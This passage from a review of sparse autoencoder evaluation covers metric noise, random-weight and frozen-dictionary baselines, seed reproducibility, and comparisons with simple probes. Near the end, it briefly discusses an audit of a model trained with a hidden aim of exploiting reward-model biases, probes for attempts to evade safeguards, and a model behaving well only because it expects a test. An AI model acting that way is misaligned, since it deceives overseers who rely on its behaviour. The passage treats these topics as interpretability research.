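He left out unlearning, which needs a model trained to follow instructions, and absorption, which detects one specific fault. He included sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing. SAE Bench's software page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, lists it beside the original. Sae-probes uses 113 datasets instead of 5, and uses held-out data to decide how strongly to regularize each classifier.

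### Noise in repeated measurements

A random seed determines details such as which texts train a probe and which latents the judge sees. If researchers always use the same seed, they get the same score every time, which makes the result reproducible in SAEBench's sense. But the score might still owe something to that particular seed. Chanin therefore ran each test five times with different seeds on the 65,000-latent SAE in the comparison above:

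| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | As a share of the score | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column gives how far apart the scores of two SAEs, each measured once, must be to exceed the difference chance usually produces. If one score has a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. Because *s* is estimated from only five runs, a 95% test allows for 2.78 of these standard deviations in either direction. The threshold is therefore 2.78 × √2 × *s*, or about 3.93*s*. For automated interpretability, this is 3.93 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016, so scores of 0.84 and 0.83 aren't enough to conclude that the first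 SAE is better.

For TPP at top-50, the threshold is nearly as large as the score itself, so a second SAE would have to score about 0.177, almost twice as much as the first, for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably.

The thresholds are uncertain. Chanin calculates that, with five runs, the true standard deviation could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The right threshold for automated interpretability could therefore be anywhere from about 0.007 to 0.032. Averaging several runs lowers the threshold, though less than the paper suggests. For three runs of each SAE, Chanin gives about 1.6*s*, but his own formula gives about 2.3*s*.

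Noise is a particular problem when researchers try many ideas and keep the one that scores best. In a discussion of the first release of *SAEBench*, Karvonen estimated that $1 was enough to train six SAEs with 16,000 latents, and thought that improving SAEs could be a good early task for AI agents. Suppose an agent makes 100 equally good variants and measures each once with SCR at top-10. The best of 100 random draws is typically 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the top variant would score about 0.02 higher, an apparent gain of over 10% due only to noise. An agent that simply kept the highest score would not notice that this gain is below Chanin's threshold of 0.031.

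### Scores that fell as SAEs trained

For the second test, Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens each. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with an L0 of 50 or 100. He measured them at 28 points during training, and the top-500 SCR and TPP scores of all four fell, as if training made the SAEs worse.

TPP scores rose during training for all four SAEs when 10 or fewer latents were removed, but fell for all four when 50 or more were removed. Chanin treats top-10 as TPP's standard setting, so the stronger objection to TPP at that setting is its noise, with a standard deviation of 39% of the score. SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at top-10. For one of them, the score fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the part of training that he analysed.

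Chanin argues that a metric that falls steadily during training must be responding to something other than quality. But some aspects of an SAE may really deteriorate, since *SAEBench* noted in 2024 that absorption gets worse with longer training. At top-10, SCR fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs but not for the two Matryoshka SAEs, which resist absorption, as one would expect if SCR were detecting real absorption. However, absorption can't easily explain the results at larger settings, where SCR fell for the Matryoshka SAEs as well.

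### A perfect dictionary that scored badly

The test on artificial data is harder to explain away. Chanin used SynthSAEBench, whose true features are known, to build artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. He then checked whether each score ranked 35 trained SAEs in the same order as the true match between latents and features. The results are rank correlations, so −1 would mean exactly the reverse order:

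| Latents removed | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | +0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | +0.60 |

These figures measure true quality by the match between directions. TPP did worse against the other measure, whether latents fire at the right times, with a correlation of −0.69 at top-10. Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, in which every latent corresponds exactly to one true feature. Even on SCR at top-10, the best result in the table, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than this dictionary, which is a serious fault in the metric.

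Removing a fixed number of latents may be part of the problem. If a perfect dictionary has exactly one latent for gender, SCR at top-10 removes that latent and nine others, which may carry information the classifier needs. A worse dictionary might spread gender across ten latents, so removing those ten would do no other harm. This would also explain why SCR began to penalize good dictionaries as more latents were removed.

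Sparse probing did much better. With a single latent, its correlation with the true match was +0.70 on questions about single features. With 16 latents, however, scores reached a ceiling, with nearly every SAE over 99% accurate on such questions, although the average match between their directions and the true features ranged only from 0.56 to 0.79. A near-perfect probing score therefore didn't mean that an SAE had fully recovered the features.

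Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. Those are two of the five tests that favoured Matryoshka SAEs in 2025, so the case for Matryoshka SAEs is now weaker. The results on RAVEL, absorption and sparse probing still support them, and they also matched the true features best on SynthSAEBench. SCR did correlate positively with true quality at top-20, the setting the *SAEBench* paper used.

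Unlike SCR and TPP, the metrics Chanin trusts do not detect errors in an SAE's decoder directions. He shuffled the decoder of a working SAE, so that each latent fired at the same times as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability barely changed, because these metrics depend only on when latents fire. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290. Steering a model requires correct directions, which sae-probes does not measure.

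### Telling similar SAEs apart

Most decisions in SAE research are between similar designs. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, which differed only in how many of its nested dictionaries had to reconstruct the activations at each training step. He trained each variant three times from different random starting points and measured 34 scores. (The 34 include several settings of the same tests.)

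He then divided the variation in each score into three parts: differences between variants, differences between random starting points for the same variant, and fluctuations within a run. For sparse probing with one latent, 5% of the variation came from the variants, 71% from the starting points and 24% from the fluctuations. A researcher who trained each variant once would mostly be comparing starting points.

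In simulations with pure noise, the variants' share exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 tries. On the real SAEs, only 7 of the 34 scores exceeded 20%: sae-probes with one latent and with five, the main RAVEL score, and four that Chanin calls core reconstruction metrics. One of those four is actually the share of latents that are alive. The other three, squared error, variance explained and cosine similarity, compare the same original activations with the same reconstructions, so they measure nearly the same thing.

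The other 27 scores may not all be flawed, because a good metric should not separate the four variants if they are equally good at finding features. The reconstruction scores ranked the variants in the same order in all three sets of runs, so the variants do differ in reconstruction, but nobody knows whether they differ in anything else. It is safer to conclude that a single run of these tests can't support a claim that one such variant is better.

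Chanin also found that the average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 on the four very different SAEs but 0.08, almost no agreement, on the Matryoshka variants. Even sparse probing with one latent and with ten latents ranked the variants in partly opposite orders (a correlation of −0.4). Each ranking contains only four SAEs, so one swap can change a correlation a lot, but the contrast between the averages fits the other results.

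### Why squared error is so steady

Reconstruction error was the steadiest kind of metric in the audit. The spread in MSE across the four different SAEs was about 14 times its fluctuation from one measurement to the next. The ratio was between 5 and 7 for sae-probes and 1.8 for automated interpretability.

This is because MSE averages over every dimension of every token in a large sample, so random errors mostly cancel out. It also needs no labels, probe, judge or random choice of latents. Training reduces it directly, so it tends to fall smoothly.

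Reconstruction error does not measure interpretability. *SAEBench* included a baseline that describes activations by their principal components. All 2,304 components together reconstruct the activations perfectly, but GPT-4o mini predicted their activity much less accurately than that of SAE latents. Reporting L0 alongside the error would reveal this problem, because nearly all the components are active on every token, but it would not reveal when an SAE has improved both numbers through feature absorption.

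*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes another failure. When SAEs were trained with limited compute on stored activations, their reconstruction error could appear to level off before they had learned a reproducible set of directions. The similarity of their decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the level expected for random dictionaries.

The Matryoshka variants in Chanin's audit show the same gap on a smaller scale. In all three sets of runs, the variant with one nested dictionary per step had the better MSE, but the variant with two scored better on sae-probes with five latents.

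A steady score can also be misleading within a single test, as with RAVEL. Across the five runs on one SAE, RAVEL's main score had a standard deviation of only 0.001, while the cause and isolation scores it averages had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If those two scores varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. The main score is much steadier than that because runs that score higher on one score lower on the other. Two SAEs with the same main score might therefore behave quite differently when someone edits a fact.

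### How far the audit goes

Chanin ran the training tests only on Gemma 2 2B, although he repeated the noise measurements on SAEs for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B and found a similar pattern. He trained each of the four different SAEs only once and each Matryoshka variant three times, which is the minimum for separating the sources of variation. The variants trained on just 300 million tokens and may not have finished improving.

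Chanin couldn't check automated interpretability or RAVEL against true features, because automated interpretability requires ordinary text and RAVEL requires a real language model. He recommends reporting both by default, but on weaker evidence than he has for sparse probing. The results of the checks on artificial data also depend on how the data are made. On three modified versions of SynthSAEBench, SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Chanin takes this as further evidence that SCR is unreliable, though each correlation is based on only five trained SAEs.

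Despite these results, Chanin believes "SAE benchmarking is solvable". He proposes using more datasets with greater variety, making the probes more reliable, and replacing the random choice of latents with a reproducible one. The move from sparse probing to sae-probes supports his view, since it reduced the standard deviation with one latent from 0.009 to 0.001. But more data can't correct for what a metric doesn't measure, and sae-probes still did not penalize the SAE with the shuffled decoder.

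## Comparisons with random dictionaries, repeated runs and simple baselines

Chanin's audit was mostly about noise. To interpret a score, researchers also need to know what it would be if the SAE had found nothing of interest. They can estimate this by running the same test on something that ought to fail it, such as a language model with random weights. They can also retrain the SAE to see whether the same latents appear again, or compare it with a simpler method on a practical task.

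### Language models with random weights

As a control in their 2023 study, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model. This kept each matrix's values but removed the arrangement produced by training. An SAE trained on the shuffled model still learned many latents for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of computer code or mathematical typesetting, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations more structure than the text alone would.

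In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual scores for latents differ between trained and random models. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version of each model, they replaced every weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomised the rest. They also tested Pythia models before any training. As a negative control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that no latent could respond consistently to a word.

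For 100 latents from each SAE, the language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations and then judged whether highlighted tokens in text examples fit them, a test called fuzzing. The score is the probability that it ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the negative control stayed close to 0.5. Reconstruction error was also often similar for the two versions. The gap in scores was wider in small models, where the randomised versions scored relatively poorly.

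A random network can produce readable latents because it applies the same random function every time. The word "file" tends to produce similar activations wherever it appears, and these differ from the activations for other words. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for "file", and the explanation "the word file" will predict its activity very well. The explanation is correct, but it describes the text and would be just as correct for a network that had learned nothing.

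The studies from 2023 and 2025 may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found single-token latents in random models. Bricken and colleagues set these aside and judged the rest, whereas each one counts as a success under an automated score. The 2025 SAEs were also trained on the residual stream, which carries each token's embedding forward, so single-token latents were probably easier to learn there than in the MLP layer of the 2023 model.

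Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each latent spreads its activity over different tokens. They used entropy, which is 0 bits if all the activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it falls equally on eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low. But entropy can't serve as a quality score by itself, because it was also consistently high in the negative control, whose latents were meaningless.

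Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores fail to show that SAEs find more in a trained model than in a random one. Other tests do show this. In the chess study by Karvonen and colleagues, SAEs captured far more of the board from the trained model than from one with random weights. A latent that detects single moves doesn't help much in finding where the pieces now stand, because that depends on the whole list of moves. Heap and colleagues suggest a different reason for the contrast, that concepts in language are sparse while useful concepts in chess often are not. Either way, a test is more likely to separate trained models from random ones if its answer can't be read directly from the tokens.

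### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trained language model but randomises part of the SAE, using three designs that limit what training can change. With a frozen decoder, the dictionary keeps its random initial directions, and training can change only which inputs activate each latent and how strongly. With a frozen encoder, each latent keeps its random encoder direction, and training can change only its threshold and its decoder direction. With a soft-frozen decoder, training can move each decoder direction, but the direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

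The SAEs had 73,728 latents and read a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three runs:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

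In a single run of an automated interpretability test, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88. Guessing would score 0.50. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate these results when they say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. No single baseline did as well as the trained SAE on every measure, and their headline figures use the frozen decoder's result for probing but the soft-frozen decoder's for RAVEL. In the team's own statistical tests on two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With only three runs of each SAE, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines are as good as the trained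 SAEs.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so any feature is nearly perpendicular to a latent's starting direction. A latent that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with that direction can still reach 0.6 with the feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent, which rules out a close match but not a partial match of 0.6.

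Under a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with the feature, the RAVEL score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, still not far below the trained SAE's scores. Learned directions explain less of that result, but the encoder could still learn. RAVEL also trains a mask that selects which latent values to copy from one fact to another. With tens of thousands of latents available, the mask may be able to produce a successful edit by combining directions that mean little individually.

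For probing, the frozen encoder is the most informative control, because probing depends only on when latents fire, which the encoder largely determines. Guessing gives 0.50, so the trained SAE is 0.22 above chance and the frozen encoder 0.14. Random patterns therefore account for about three-fifths of the trained SAE's apparent success. This is less surprising given that the test picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and that random directions in BERT had looked as meaningful as its neurons. The remaining two-fifths is more plausibly due to what the encoder learned.

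The team also ran a test on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at once. When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but had a close match for only 3 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was solvable. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43%, and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK's success did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one.

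Korznikov and colleagues present all this as criticism of the metrics, not a rejection of SAEs, and suggest comparing any new design with frozen versions. Such comparisons also help researchers judge the metrics. For example, Klotz and colleagues found that the average MonoScore barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

### Training the same SAE again

If SAEs find the features a network really has, their random initial weights should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) with two SAEs on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

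The researchers used an algorithm that matches each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other and maximizes the average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

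Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in an average run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Latents that recurred in more runs tended to have better explanations, but some unshared ones were also readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87, although its similarity to the latent paired with it in the other SAE was only 0.10. Someone who uses a single SAE to list a model's concepts will therefore miss some that another run would have found.

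The overlap fell when SAEs had more latents or more active latents, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, standard and Gated SAEs were more repeatable than TopK SAEs, even though TopK had reconstructed GPT-2's activations better than standard SAEs at the same L0. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't give a universal list of the features a model uses.

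Bricken and colleagues had found more encouraging results with a different measure. They trained a second one-layer language model from another random start, trained an SAE on it, and looked for the latent whose activity best matched each latent in the first SAE. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, and the Arabic latent's best match had a correlation of 0.91. Activity can be correlated across two language models even when their directions are unrelated. But half of the latents had a match weaker than 0.72, so this finding does not contradict the later result.

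In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined the unshared latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent in one run had a counterpart in the others, comparing only decoder directions and using the same cut-off of 0.7. The average was about 75%. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between. The difference from the 30% on Llama may come from the model, the smaller dictionary or the easier criterion, so no single percentage describes how repeatable SAEs are.

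Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They did this to make the comparison fairer, because the unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%.

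Some of the instability seems to come from different SAEs dividing the same part of the activations in different ways. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE did almost equally well on another, although the individual latents did not match. Dense latents are ambiguous in the same way. By the team's measure, the unstable latents occupied about 60% of the available dimensions, so the shared region is not small.

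Matched latents may not represent the same feature, because a latent that mixes two features equally can narrowly pass the cut-off as a counterpart of either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends that studies report how many matched pairs also pass a test of their effects on the output. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) recommends comparing groups of latents and whole dictionaries as well as single latents.

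Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that consistency should become a standard measure of quality. They match the latents of two runs one to one and average the similarities. They report that TopK SAEs on a language model can reach 0.80, and that on artificial data the score tracks how well SAEs recover the true features. Many latents can still be unshared when the average is 0.80. If 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, the average would be 0.80, but 30% of the latents would fall below the usual cut-off.

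Consistency helps anyone who wants to build on another team's latents, and it need not reduce accuracy much. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, built a new SAE from those that recurred most often and trained it briefly. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

But a stable latent can still be wrong, because every run may make the same mistake. Training rewards feature absorption, and it rewards mixed features when L0 is too low, so SAEs from many starting points could all learn the same faults. Principal components are the same every time they are computed from the same data, apart from their signs, yet they did much worse than SAE latents on SAEBench's automated interpretability test. SAEs can also agree because they started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind used one random seed for all the SAEs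 in its Gemma Scope collection, which may partly explain similar latents in neighbouring layers.

### Simple methods on practical tasks

A dictionary could outperform every random control and still be a poor choice for a particular task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined this for probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, whose 113 datasets later became the basis of sae-probes. They chose conditions in which SAEs ought to help, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the data. These conditions were few labelled examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts.

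With so many datasets, an SAE probe will outperform the other probes on some by luck. The researchers therefore compared two sets of methods, one with only ordinary probes on the raw activations and one that also included SAE probes. For each dataset, they picked the method from each set that did best on validation data and tested it on new data. Adding SAE probes brought no consistent improvement. SAE latents revealed some mislabelled data and misleading cues, but the researchers found that simple methods could reveal them too.

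In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of steering Gemma 2 models. Steering with an SAE means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations while it writes. A language model judged whether the text expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive. SAEs also did poorly at detecting concepts, and a better detector was made by averaging the activations on texts with the concept and subtracting the average on texts without it.

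The concepts in AxBench came from automatic labels for SAE latents, which could explain part of the failure. These labels describe the text on which a latent fires, which may not be the text it helps to produce. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) reported in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that few latents are good at both detecting a concept in text and steering the output towards it. When they chose latents by their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. This weakens the case against SAE directions, but it also means an explanation with a high score can be a poor guide to a latent's effect on the output.

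Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a task closer to AI safety, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported that a simple linear probe on the raw activations did very well, even on attempts to evade the model's safeguards that differed from the probe's training examples. Single SAE latents did poorly. Probes on several latents fitted the familiar prompts but did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training SAEs on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority, though it expected to keep using SAEs as one tool among others.

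In all these comparisons, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had examples of it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that working with known concepts is the wrong use for SAEs. An SAE needs no labels, so it may reveal a concept that researchers haven't thought of and therefore couldn't train a probe for.

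Their best evidence comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), by many of the same researchers. They trained SAEs on numerical representations of texts, found latents that predicted an outcome, such as headline clicks, and had a language model describe those latents. On real datasets, this method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as other methods. The random-baseline problem is less serious here because the researchers tested each hypothesis on held-out data, where a hypothesis from a meaningless latent would usually fail.

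The evidence is less clear for discovering hidden properties of a language model. SAEs did not reliably help in Anthropic's 2026 audit of a model trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, whereas natural language autoencoders did. Dependence on the random seed is also a bigger problem for discovery than for detection, because an investigator who doesn't know what to look for can't tell when a run has missed it.

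### Usefulness as the standard

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew a general lesson from such results in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They argue that researchers should start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. A more complex method, such as an SAE, is justified if it does something the simple ones can't. Their reason is that explanations are hard to judge directly. A researcher can find a dictionary convincing for years without learning that it is wrong, but it is easy to see when a method doesn't detect harmful prompts.

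The same month, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's study of GPT-4, defended the older aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. In his view, knowing the mechanism helps most when several explanations fit the same behaviour. For example, a model may behave well because it has good aims or because it expects a test, and its later behaviour could differ depending on which is true. A probe that detects harmful prompts with 99% accuracy does not show what the model does with that information, or whether the probe will still work on a different kind of prompt.

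Results from 2026 support judging methods by their usefulness, but they also weaken the case for treating usefulness as evidence that explanations are correct. Sae-probes, which scores SAEs on labelled classification tasks, was the most reliable measure in Chanin's audit. Natural language autoencoders proved useful even though their explanations contained many false claims, and researchers might have abandoned them if they had tested only for truthfulness.

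Soft-frozen SAEs, whose directions had to stay near random ones, edited facts in Gemma as well as fully trained SAEs did, with RAVEL scores of 0.73 and 0.72. Either kind will do to change a fact, but the two dictionaries are different, and the scores give no reason to prefer one to someone who wants to know how Gemma represents that fact.

Usefulness also depends on the task and on how hard researchers have worked on the alternatives. AxBench's ranking of SAEs changed when Arad and colleagues selected latents from the same SAEs differently. Tasks with known answers are the easiest to score, and labelled probes also have their greatest advantage on them. To test whether a method can find something nobody has yet observed, such as a hidden aim, researchers have to plant it in a model first, as in Anthropic's audit. This gives them a known answer, but only for the kinds of aim they thought to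 plant.
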